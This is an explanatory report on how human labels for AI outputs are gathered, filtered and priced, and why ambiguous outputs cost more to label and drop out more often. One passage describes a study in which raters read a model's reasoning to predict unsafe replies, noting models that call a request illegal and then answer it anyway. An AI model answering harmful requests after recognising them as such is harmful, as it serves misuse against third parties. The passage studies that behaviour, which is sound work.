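# The cost and selectivity of human labelling in the evaluation of AI outputs

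## What is a human label, and where can an output drop out before getting one?

A human label is a person's recorded judgement of an AI system's output, such as a mark out of five for a chatbot's answer or a choice between two summaries. Developers and researchers collect labels because nobody has a formula for the quality of most writing. A program can check a sum more easily than it can judge whether a letter of complaint is good. Mei, Hsu and colleagues note in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) that researchers still treat human judgement as the gold standard for long texts of this kind.

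Labels cost money and time, so nobody labels everything. Budgets, annotators' patience and the rules dataset builders use to clean the data afterwards all affect which outputs end up with a label. If these factors favour outputs that are plainly good or plainly bad, a dataset can contain only correct judgements and still misrepresent the system. They do not always do so, since some teams deliberately look for hard or failed outputs.

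In this report, an item is a single output, a pair of outputs or a test task to be judged. A rater is anyone who gives labels, whether a crowd worker, an expert or an ordinary user. A clear case is an item that almost all careful raters would label the same way, and an unclear case is one on which they hesitate, call a tie or disagree. A mediocre answer is still a clear case if every rater would mark it three out of five.

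### What the labels are for

The oldest use of human labels is to score a system. Raters label a sample of its outputs, and the team reports the average rating or the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the system's output to a competitor's.

Labels also train systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for adjusting a language model towards what people like, the model writes two answers to one prompt and a rater says which is better. The two outputs with their verdict form a preference pair. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an output, and they then adjust the language model to earn high predicted scores. The usual formula, which appears in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), turns a difference in scores into a probability:

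P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score for an output, given the prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to fit the probabilities to raters' choices. If the pairs include no outputs of some kind, the reward model has to extrapolate from other kinds.

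The newest use of human labels is to check an automated judge, an AI model that labels outputs in place of a person. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item in a test collection, combine them into one label per item, and measure how often the judge gives the same label. A judge that does well may go on to label far more outputs than people will ever look at. The check doesn't reveal the judge's mistakes on kinds of output that are missing from the human labels, so a gap in those labels can affect many more outputs than the test collection contains.

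### The common forms

The simplest label is a single score, either a yes or no ("is this reply harmful?") or a point on a scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical five-point scale, on which 5 means a correct, clear and notably helpful answer, 3 means an acceptable one and 1 means an incorrect or unhelpful one.

Preference pairs require less of the rater, who only has to compare two outputs. Many scales also record the margin, or how much better one output is than the other. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". An eight-point version has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still favour one output. Reward-model training often discards the margin and keeps only the winner. The winner isn't necessarily correct, because it may only be less wrong than the other output.

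A checklist, or rubric, breaks the judgement into criteria. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had raters answer yes or no to ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and needless refusal, while other raters gave the same outputs one overall score. They argued that a single score hides the trade-offs behind it. Some checklists also allow the answer "not applicable". If an output meets three of five criteria and one does not apply, a scorer can exclude that one and report three out of four.

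These designs differ most in how they record a rater's doubt. On a five-point scale, unsure raters tend to choose the middle, and if there is a tie option, they can choose that. A forced choice doesn't record doubt, so a "yes" from a rater who found both "yes" and "no" reasonable looks the same as a "yes" from a rater who was certain.

### One reply on its way to the dataset

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The reply is mostly right but leaves out an exception that may or may not apply. This unclear case can drop out at any of six points before getting a human label.

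**Production.** The reply exists only because someone asked the question and a system answered it. For a test or a training set, the research team chooses the prompts and the systems. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took their prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models answer each. Later steps could not have added a tenant's question if those collections didn't contain one.

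**Sampling.** The team then draws a subset of the pool. It may sample at random, take some outputs from each topic and difficulty level, or pick the comparisons on which several reward models disagree most, which favours hard items. An automatic filter may remove replies with private or offensive content before any person sees them. In a consumer app, users largely determine the sample by giving some replies a thumbs up or down and skipping the rest.

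**Showing.** A reply in the sample still needs a rater. Large buyers usually hire a data company to recruit and schedule raters, and the two agree on the instructions. Project managers commonly add items with known answers to the queue and flag raters who get too many of them wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this practice among the standard stages of a labelling project. Our reply drops out if the money runs out before its turn, if nobody available knows tenancy law, or if its rater fails the checks and the managers discard that rater's work. Buyers also expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, when raters are still learning the task.

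The rater then decides whether to label the output or skip it, within the options that the designers allow. Physicians who judged AI answers for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) could choose "Abstain". Raters in *DKL* (2026), a paper on a training method for language models, could mark the question itself as ill-formed. Such options keep guesses out of the data, but they also let unclear items drop out. Without them, the rater may guess or close the task without reporting a problem.

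Most careful projects ask several raters about each item and merge their answers into a gold label, the single label that is then treated as correct. The project team picks the rule for merging them. Majority vote, averaging and discussion until the raters agree are all common. Some teams call in a further expert when the raters split, or use a statistical model that gives more weight to raters with a better record. The choice of rule can change the label. If three raters give a reply 4, 4 and 1, the most frequent mark is 4 and the average is 3. Sometimes nobody consciously chooses the rule. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, traced a pipeline in which an undocumented default usually kept one particular rater's version and discarded the other's when two raters differed and no third person stepped in.

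*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement with an error, and splits the error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the rater, and momentary lapses such as those caused by tiredness. Adding raters reduces the effect of lapses and individual tendencies, but does not remove an ambiguity that all the raters face. Chew, Eckman and colleagues also allow that, for some questions, the true label may differ from person to person.

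**Filtering.** Last, the dataset builders decide what to keep. They may delete items that any rater called invalid, items on which raters disagreed widely, or any item without full agreement. Wang and colleagues use rules of the first two kinds. Later users can filter again, for example by leaving ties out of reward-model training. The tenancy reply, rated 4, 4 and 1, is clearly at risk of being dropped at this stage, even though three people have already judged it.

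### Labelling rate, coverage and reliability

The labelling rate is the probability that an item of a given kind ends up with a label in the final dataset. It is the product of the chances of getting through each step. In an invented example, a team samples one output in ten, regardless of kind. Raters label 98% of the clear cases in the sample and 80% of the unclear ones, and the final filter keeps 95% of the labelled clear cases and half of the labelled unclear ones. The labelling rates are therefore 9.3% for clear cases and 4% for unclear ones. If unclear cases make up 30% of what the system produces in use, they make up about 16% of the dataset.

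This damage comes from the difference between the labelling rates, not from a low rate by itself. If 4% of each kind had been labelled, the dataset would be smaller but would have the right mixture.

Coverage is how fully a dataset includes the kinds of output that occur in use. Reliability is how closely a score measured on the dataset matches the score on the outputs the dataset represents. (Statisticians also use "reliability" for a different property, how well a measurement distinguishes one case from another.) Accurate labels guarantee neither coverage nor reliability. Someone who measures a garden's temperature with an excellent thermometer, but only at midday, can get the average wrong even though every reading is correct. If the days are at 20 degrees and the nights at 10, the readings will average 20 instead of 15, and neither a finer thermometer nor another year of midday readings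 will help. Survey researchers distinguish measurement error, where the readings are inaccurate, from representation error, where the sample doesn't match the population. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed samples, starts from this distinction.

Poor coverage makes the score wrong only if the missing kind of output would have scored differently from the labelled ones. Similarly, measuring a garden's temperature only at noon would give the right average, by luck, if the garden were just as warm at night.

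### Why the reason for a gap matters

Much of the vocabulary statisticians use for gaps in data goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, explain it with a school survey that asks pupils about their weight. If some pupils lose the questionnaire by accident, their answers are "missing completely at random", and the remaining ones are still a fair sample. If teenagers of a certain age rebel and refuse to answer, the school can allow for this because it knows every pupil's age. These answers are "missing at random", a misleading name because the gaps are random only among pupils of the same age. If some overweight pupils don't answer because they are embarrassed about their weight, their answers are "missing not at random", because the value itself causes the gap.

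The same reasoning applies to labels. A server fault that wipes out a random batch costs money but does not bias the results. Skipping replies by length can bias them, but the team can correct for this because the length of every reply is on record. Suppose a system writes 60 short replies and 40 long ones, and raters label all the short ones but only 10 of the long ones. They approve 48 of the short replies (80%) and 5 of the long (50%). The raw approval rate is 53 out of 70, or 76%. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%.

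That repair assumes that the 10 long replies with labels resemble the 30 without. If raters picked the long replies that were easy to judge, the 50% is wrong, and no one can detect the error from the existing labels. The same problem arises when items drop out because of their quality or difficulty, as the tenancy reply might. Mohan and Pearl consider it almost impossible for a working statistician to decide whether data in a real problem are missing at random. They recommend writing down what causes the gaps, and they show that some quantities can be recovered even when values are missing not at random, provided that the assumed causes are right. For labels, this means recording which items were skipped or deleted and why, information that a finished dataset may not include.

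### Agreement, and agreement by luck

The most common check on label quality is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters, or a rater and an automated judge, give the same label. With more than two raters, analysts usually average this rate over all pairs.

The figure can flatter. Imagine two raters who never read the outputs and each stamp "acceptable" on a random 90% of them. Both say "acceptable" on 81% of items and both say "unacceptable" on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time while knowing nothing. Chance-corrected measures exist for this reason. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

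κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two people would reach by labelling at random, each with his or her own habitual share of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two stampers. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a medical example. Two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate; one calls 6 abnormal, the other calls those 6 and 3 more abnormal. They agree on 17 of 20, or 85%. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52, so kappa is about 0.69. For labels on a scale, a weighted version counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

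Kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree. If both raters find 95% of outputs acceptable and agree on 93% of items, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.26. It is therefore safer to read kappa and raw agreement together. High agreement also does not prove that the labels are right, since two raters can share a misunderstanding. Both measures describe only the items that remain in the comparison, so deleting the items on which raters disagreed raises the agreement rate even though the raters were no more careful.

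## What does a human judgement of an AI output cost?

Most of the money in a labelled dataset pays for people's time, so a budget starts with a multiplication:

cost = items × raters per item × hours per judgement × hourly pay + overheads

If a team wants labels for 1,000 chatbot replies like the one about the deposit, and three raters each spend two minutes on every reply, the work takes 100 hours. Prolific, a website where researchers recruit crowd workers, recommends paying $12 an hour, according to *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND. At that rate, the raters earn $1,200 in total.

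On top of the raters' pay, Prolific charges academic customers a fee of one third for recruiting, which brings the total to $1,600. If one reply in ten is a check with a known answer, the team has to pay for about 1,110 replies to get 1,000 labels, and the total rises to nearly $1,800. Someone also has to adjudicate, or settle disagreements between raters. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, estimated that a moderator would have added 25% to the cost of their own labelling project. The same increase would bring the invented project to about $2,200. Training adds more, because raters expect to be paid while they learn the task. RAND paid its essay graders their normal wage while they worked through eight practice questions.

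The cost of a label is mainly the time it takes multiplied by the labeller's rate of pay, so a label that takes twice as long, from someone who earns ten times as much, costs twenty times as much. The team also pays for items it later discards, so the cost per item in the finished dataset is the total bill divided by the number of items kept.

### Hourly pay

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects pay rates from the public job boards of companies that hire raters and other AI trainers. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For each kind of work, the table gives the median rates at the lowest- and highest-paying platforms.

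| Kind of work | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| English-language roles | $12 | $160 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |

Part of the spread in pay arises because the platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in a typical kind of work, and the medians for law, medicine and finance taken together ran from $24 to $300. Knowing that a project employed lawyers is therefore not enough to estimate its cost.

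Individual adverts list higher rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate for oncologists at up to $500 an hour and adds that some labelling tasks take several hours. The $500 figure looks like a ceiling, since *Oncologist*, an advert from Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of AI training data, lists $180 to $400. Two other suppliers offer less: Terac offers $130 to $350, and Fixpoint offers $100 to $200 in its advert *Contract*.

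In a worked example, Unell and colleagues assume that each medical text takes five minutes to label at $500 an hour, which comes to $41.67 a label. At $180 an hour, the same label would cost $15. For a case that takes two hours, one doctor's opinion would cost $1,000 at the top rate of $500 an hour.

Advertised rates differ from what AI laboratories pay because most of this work goes through vendors. According to aitrainer.work, an independent job site, Mercor charges its client a fee on top of the worker's hourly rate. The client may also be paying several people for one finished item. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows Katya, an out-of-work content marketer who saw an advert for copywriting from $45 an hour and later joined Mercor. On her first project there, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking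 criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review.

Hourly rates are also a poor guide to what raters earn in a year, because work isn't always available. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined it, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

### The price of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 500 programming tasks for testing AI models. Each task gives the model a real bug report and the code it refers to, and automatic tests check whether the model's fix works. To build the set, OpenAI hired 93 professional Python developers to review 1,699 tasks from an older collection. Three developers judged whether each task's bug report was clear and its tests were fair, and OpenAI kept only tasks that passed on both counts. The developers reviewed test tasks, not AI outputs, but having people review AI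 outputs involves the same kind of cost.

Oliva and colleagues estimate that the reviewing took 2,265.3 engineer-hours. Each of the 1,699 tasks was reviewed three times, for a total of 5,097 reviews averaging about 27 minutes each. The total time comes to about 4.5 hours for each of the 500 tasks that were kept.

To turn hours into money we need a wage. Oliva and colleagues put manual labelling at around $100,000 per 1,000 tasks, which implies about $75 an hour. At that rate:

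- one review costs $33;
- a task with three reviews costs $100;
- the whole job costs about $170,000;
- each task in the final dataset costs about $340.

The last figure is more than three times the second because 1,199 of the 1,699 reviewed tasks are not in the final set. About 71% of the money went on them. This spending was necessary because the flawed tasks could only be identified by reviewing them, but a buyer who budgets $100 a task for a clean dataset of this kind will run out of money early. The wage matters just as much, since the total ranges from about $68,000 at the lowest platform median for software work ($30) to $249,000 at the highest ($110). Adding a moderator at 25% extra would raise the total at the $75 wage to about $212,000.

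Oliva and colleagues don't show how they got their estimate of the hours. It equals 1,699 tasks at exactly 80 minutes each, so it probably comes from an assumed time per task rather than from timesheets. Their own experience supports it, though. Seven software researchers, including the paper's first four authors, tried to label 840 similar tasks with two people on each. This took seven weeks and about 882 person-hours, or 31 to 32 minutes a review.

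That project also had costs that the simple formula leaves out. The labellers needed up to two hours to learn each new program before they could judge anything. Labelling 800 tasks would therefore cost more if they were spread evenly over 80 programs than over ten. All seven labellers reported burnout, and their agreement never reached the minimum the team had set for trusting the labels. The team gave up on manual labelling and built an automatic system instead.

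### Is labelling dearer than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 the industry spent about 3.1 times as much on data labelling as on the computing that trained the leading models. For labelling, they added up revenue estimates for the major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For computing, they used the total reported training costs of top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2.

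The two totals aren't directly comparable. Vendor revenue covers sales to all customers, including those that made none of the listed models. It also comes from much more than judgements. On Katya's first project, for example, people mostly wrote material for a model to learn from. Zhu and Kang count only the marginal cost of each model's final training run. They say they exclude earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Their total also omits computing for experiments, abandoned runs and models that aren't on the list. If these omitted costs came to 2.1 times the computing cost they counted, the labelling and computing totals would be equal.

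Vendor revenue also excludes any labelling that laboratories do with their own staff. This error runs in the other direction, but it seems unlikely to be large enough to cancel the other errors. I read the 3.1 as evidence that human data had become a major expense by 2024, comparable with a final training run, but not as evidence that laboratories spend more on people than on chips.

Their growth figure is weaker. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, against 1.3-fold for computing, and attribute this largely to Mercor. But Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, which is too little to dominate a total that includes about $870 million for Scale AI alone. The 88 is more likely an average of the vendors' separate growth rates, which gives a small, fast-growing firm as much weight as a large one.

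Zhu and Kang also estimate labelling costs for two individual models. MiniMax-M1 needed about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 an example, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, labels for 600 examples would have cost $60,000 at the same rate, compared with $360 for computing. The $100 is in line with the cost of a programming task reviewed by three developers. But it is still an assumption about what people would have charged, and we can't tell from the MiniMax estimate what the company paid.

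Newer figures show that spending on human data has grown, but they don't include the computing totals needed to update the ratio. Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025), a recruiter's blog post, cites a *Time* magazine estimate that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. At that rate, Mercor would pay its contractors about $1.5 billion a year, well above Scale AI's entire revenue for 2024, and that excludes Mercor's own fee.

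### What an automated judge costs

The RAND study by Dev and colleagues directly compared the price of human and machine grading. They took four collections of work that people had already graded: school essays, answers to specialised biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and chatbot responses to harmful requests. They had five AI models from 2024 and 2025 grade the same work, then measured the gap between each model's grade and the human experts' grade as a share of the grading scale.

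They tried five ways of instructing the models. The simplest put the whole marking guide, the question and the answer into one prompt. Others included having a model rewrite the guide, splitting it into smaller criteria, and letting software tune the wording. The simple prompt usually did best. Its error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the older or smaller automated judges used as a baseline.

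For two of the collections, Dev and colleagues also hired people without special expertise. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers. After adjustment for differences between graders, the best automated judge's error was lower than the assistants' by 3 points on the essays and 1.5 points on biology. The biology gap could easily be chance. With so few graders, this comparison is a pilot, and Dev and colleagues calculated that it was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

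The price gap is much harder to doubt. An assistant took five hours over 47 essays, which cost $300 at RAND's rate of $60 an hour. The model GPT-4.1 graded the same number for $0.19. The biology answers cost $240 by hand and $0.16 by machine. Dev and colleagues conclude that the machine was about 1,500 times cheaper. At Prolific's rates the ratio drops to about 400 for biology and 420 for the essays. (The study prints 726 for the essays, which doesn't follow from its own costs.)

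These sums leave out the cost of expert grading. Two or three trained graders had already marked every essay, and three biologists with doctorates had marked every biology answer. Without their grades, nobody could have known that the automated judge graded well. Dev and colleagues recommend using automated judges to replace or supplement nonexpert graders, and they urge developers to check each judge against experts before using it.

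So the cost of a checked automated judge has two parts:

cost = expert labels for the check + items × machine price per item

If three biologists each spend four hours labelling the 48 answers at $100 an hour, the labels cost $1,200. The machine then grades further answers at a third of a cent each. Including the expert labels, the average cost per answer is about 12 cents over 10,000 answers and less than half a cent over a million. The labels account for nearly all of the cost at 10,000 answers and about a quarter at a million. A new subject or kind of output requires another check, which needs more expert labels.

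The table puts the costs of single judgements side by side.

| Item | Time per human judgement | Hourly rate | One human judgement | Machine price per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essay (Dev and colleagues) | 6.4 minutes | $60 | $6.38 | $0.004 |
| Biology answer (Dev and colleagues) | 5 minutes | $60 | $5.00 | $0.003 |
| Programming task (Oliva and colleagues) | 27 minutes | $75 | $33 | $0.005 or $0.51 |
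| Medical text (Unell and colleagues) | 5 minutes, assumed | $500 | $41.67 | not given |

Oliva and colleagues give two contradictory machine prices for the programming task. Their main result is $5.10 per 1,000 tasks, but they later mention $0.51 per task, which is a hundred times more. Even the higher price is a small fraction of what one developer's review costs.

### Why the human price rises while the machine price falls

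People read at a roughly fixed speed, so better hardware doesn't shorten the time they need to judge an output. When AI systems produced short chat replies, a rater could judge one in a minute or two. A long report or a large change to a program can take half an hour or more, and aitrainer.work tells applicants to expect 45 to 60 minutes per task.

Expertise raises the other term in the formula, the hourly rate. Almost anyone can see that a reply is rude or off the subject, so a buyer can hire from a huge pool at $12 an hour. As systems improve, more of their remaining mistakes are ones only a specialist would notice. Terac, which is recruiting oncologists, tells them that the dangerous failures are confident, well-formatted treatment plans with, say, one uncorrected dose. It has a reason to flatter them, but the point is sound, because a crowd worker would probably approve such a plan.

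The cost of a judgement is the time it takes multiplied by the hourly rate. A two-minute judgement at $16 an hour, including Prolific's fee, costs 53 cents. A 30-minute judgement by a lawyer at $140 an hour costs $70, or about 130 times as much. Getting that judgement from three lawyers costs $210.

The price of an automated judgement depends on how much text the model reads and writes, and the rate is the same for a cancer treatment plan as for a joke. Oliva and colleagues paid $0.11 per 1,000 tasks to have one model judge whether bug reports were clear, and $4.99 to have another judge the tests, which meant reading far more code. Even the higher price is only half a cent a task. Buyers can also switch to a cheaper model. Oliva and colleagues estimated that both judgements together would cost about $55 per 1,000 tasks with GPT-4o and about $3 with its smaller version, GPT-4o mini.

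The machine made more errors on the tests, which took more reading and more knowledge of the code to judge, than on the bug reports. The smaller model matched the developers' majority verdict on 87% of the bug reports, slightly more often than the larger model. On the tests, the smaller model matched it only 42% of the time, against 68% for the larger one. When people reviewed the finished system's labels directly, they accepted 93.5% of those for bug reports but only 60% of those for tests.

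If machines take over the short and simple items, the human work that remains is longer and more specialised, so the average human label becomes more expensive even if wages don't rise. Statistical methods can reduce the number of human labels needed by combining them with many machine ones, but the human labels still have to come from people who can tell a good treatment plan from a bad one.

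## Why do unclear outputs cost more to label than clear ones?

An unclear item can cost more to label, even at the same hourly rate, because it takes each rater longer and may need more raters. For example, the first rater reads the chatbot's reply about the deposit twice, the second disagrees with the first, and the project then pays a third person to decide. A rude or irrelevant reply would have needed only a quick look from each of two raters.

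### Time to decide

People choose more slowly when they like two options almost equally. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) traces this finding to experiments in psychology and neuroscience, which researchers usually explain with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for A or B until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. If A is much better, most of the evidence favours A and the total reaches the threshold quickly, but if the two are nearly equal, the evidence for one cancels out the evidence for the other and the total takes longer to reach either threshold.

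The model also limits how large the delay can be. For a rater with fixed thresholds, the average deciding time is proportional to

(2p − 1) / ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that the rater picks the better option. A near toss-up (p = 0.55) takes 37% longer than a fairly clear choice (p = 0.9). Reading time comes on top and need not differ between the two. The model doesn't cover a rater who stops to look up tenancy law, which could take far longer.

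Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, timed three experts as they made 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about whether high-school students had explained a piece of maths properly to a chatbot. The experts were unanimous on 90% of the decisions. Adjusted for each expert's usual pace, the split decisions took 0.93 standard deviations longer than the unanimous ones, which is a large difference. But the correlation between time and disagreement was only 0.32, so a slow decision is weak evidence that raters will disagree about an item. The experts were judging students' work rather than AI outputs, and the median decision took about four seconds.

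If slow answers indicate weak preferences, telling a reward model how long each answer took should help it learn how strong the preferences were. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons of AI-generated text by 227 crowd workers, and found that the timings didn't help, though information about how far the raters agreed did. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's long form, which also asked for categories and justifications, obscured the time spent choosing.

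Reading probably accounts for much of the labelling time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. Marking the good and bad passages as well took only 36 seconds more. Raters also differ greatly in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared 60 pairs of short stories, and the slowest rater's median time per pair was almost four times the fastest's. A study could easily miss the effect of unclear items if it doesn't compare each rater's time on an item with that rater's usual pace.

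### How many raters make a reliable majority?

The need for more raters can raise the cost far more than slow decisions do. Suppose an item has two possible labels, one of them right, and each rater independently picks the right one with probability p. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 this is 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%, so three raters are enough for 95% accuracy. For any odd number of raters n, the chance of a right majority is

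Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n.

A shortcut works for large groups. The number of right votes averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The majority goes wrong if the right votes fall below n/2, which is n(p − ½) below their average. To keep that risk to 5%, this gap must be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

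n ≈ 2.71 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

The formula gives 65 raters at p = 0.6 and 268 at p = 0.55, while the exact sums give 67 and 269. The formula divides by the square of the rater's advantage over a coin toss, so halving that advantage roughly quadruples the number of raters needed. Each vote in the table costs 53 cents, the price of a two-minute judgement by a crowd worker on Prolific.

| Chance that one rater is right | Raters needed for a 95% reliable majority | Cost per item | Accuracy with only three raters |
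|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | $1.60 | 97% |
| 0.8 | 7 | $3.73 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 67 | $36 | 65% |
| 0.55 | 269 | $143 | 57% |

A project is unlikely to pay for 269 votes on one chatbot reply. If it pays for three votes on every item, clear and unclear items cost about the same, but the labels for the unclear ones are much less accurate.

The calculation assumes that all raters have the same p for an item, that p is above one half, and that their errors are independent. It's reasonable to let p depend on the item, since texts that divide one group of raters can also divide another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 crowd workers texts that other human coders had already labelled. Two crowd workers' labels for the same text were 10 percentage points more likely to differ if the earlier coders had disagreed about it.

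The other assumptions are less likely to hold. If a reply is wrong but persuasive, p may fall below one half, and adding raters then makes a wrong majority more likely. Raters can also make the same mistake. If a badly worded instruction misleads all of them on one item in ten, the majority can't be right on more than 90% of items, however many raters there are.

Adding more raters doesn't help either when there is no single right answer. Suppose 55% of tenants would reasonably find the deposit reply helpful and 45% would reasonably find it too vague. A vote among 269 of them would very probably show which group is larger, but it wouldn't show that the smaller group is mistaken. If tenants were split exactly in half, the majority among any odd number of raters would be equally likely to go either way.

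### Third votes, adjudication and skipping

Some projects save money by adding a rater only when the first ones don't settle an item. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, two physicians judged each AI answer in the main part of the dataset against a reference answer. They reached no majority on 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%). A further physician then judged those answers and settled 2,537. Each disputed answer needed at least three ratings instead of two. The extra physician also had to judge all five answers to a question even if only one was in dispute, and those additional votes turned 120 settled answers into ties.

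Even with three raters, some items need further review. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three people labelled each item. Of the 243 items in the final set, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had two matching labels, and 11 had three different labels. Reviewers then had to examine the unresolved cases and assign final labels.

Few studies publish skip rates for different kinds of item, but the physicians' study provides some. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Rates varied widely between physicians, and a quarter of them abstained on more than 41% of answers to the hardest questions. Difficulty isn't the same as unclearness, though. The instructions reserved "Abstain" for raters who lacked the expertise to judge, and the physicians agreed poorly about which questions were hard. An abstention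 also doesn't remove an item if somebody else labels it, and only 2% of the answers ended without an agreed label.

Admitting doubt doesn't necessarily save raters time. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters scoring AI answers about climate change took slightly longer to choose "I don't know" than to choose the middle of the scale.

These studies give only indirect evidence that unclear items cost more to label. A direct test would use one panel to identify which AI outputs are unclear, then record how long a second panel spends on each output and which ones it skips. None of these studies did both.

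### Summaries and written reasoning

Researchers met the problem when they first trained language models on human preferences. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues hired raters through Scale AI to choose the best of four summaries of a news article or an online post. They grouped the summaries so that raters would have to read the original only once for several outputs.

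Often every summary was flawed, and the rater had to decide which fault was worse. One might get a name wrong while another left out the main point. Ziegler and colleagues struggled to make these choices consistently even when they labelled the summaries themselves. On summaries of online posts, pairs of researchers chose the same one 61% of the time and pairs of hired raters 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The low agreement made careless raters hard to identify, since an honest rater would also disagree with the researchers on many items.

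Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more labels would remove all these difficulties. They suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems instead of ranking it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

In a later study, people found a task hard even though it had a definite right answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked seven raters to predict whether a model's reply to a harmful request would be safe, meaning a refusal, or unsafe. The raters saw the request and the reasoning the model had written before replying. They were computer science graduate students who already worked with language models. Each judged 60 examples, and one group also received 100 labelled examples to learn from.

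The group with the training examples was right 76% of the time, and the group without them 78%. Agreement was lower in the trained group, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.29 against 0.50. With only seven people, the results don't establish that training did harm, but they give no sign that it helped. The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because up to 75% of the replies in some of the study's data were unsafe, so a rater could do well there by always answering "unsafe".

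One rater estimated that studying the 100 training examples fully would take at least 12 hours, or about seven minutes each. A footnote in the same paper gives one rater's estimate as 20 hours. Another rater spent more than an hour on the examples and still found no consistent strategy. The reasoning often contained conflicting signs, as when a model noted that a request was illegal and then answered it anyway. Some raters resorted to clues such as the length of the reasoning or words like "illegal", but these were unreliable.

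If seven raters judged independently and each had a 78% chance of being right on every item, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time. Raters who follow the same misleading clue will make the same mistakes, so real majorities on this task would probably do worse, and adding raters can't make up for information that is missing from the text.

### What hesitation costs the rater

The costs described so far fall on the buyer, but raters can also lose out by taking care over an unclear item. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Only 30% said they were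 paid for time when no tasks were available.

The survey's sponsors campaign on these issues, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, the survey is direct evidence of what the respondents experienced. It didn't compare labels made under tight and generous time limits, so any effect of time pressure on the labels is an inference.

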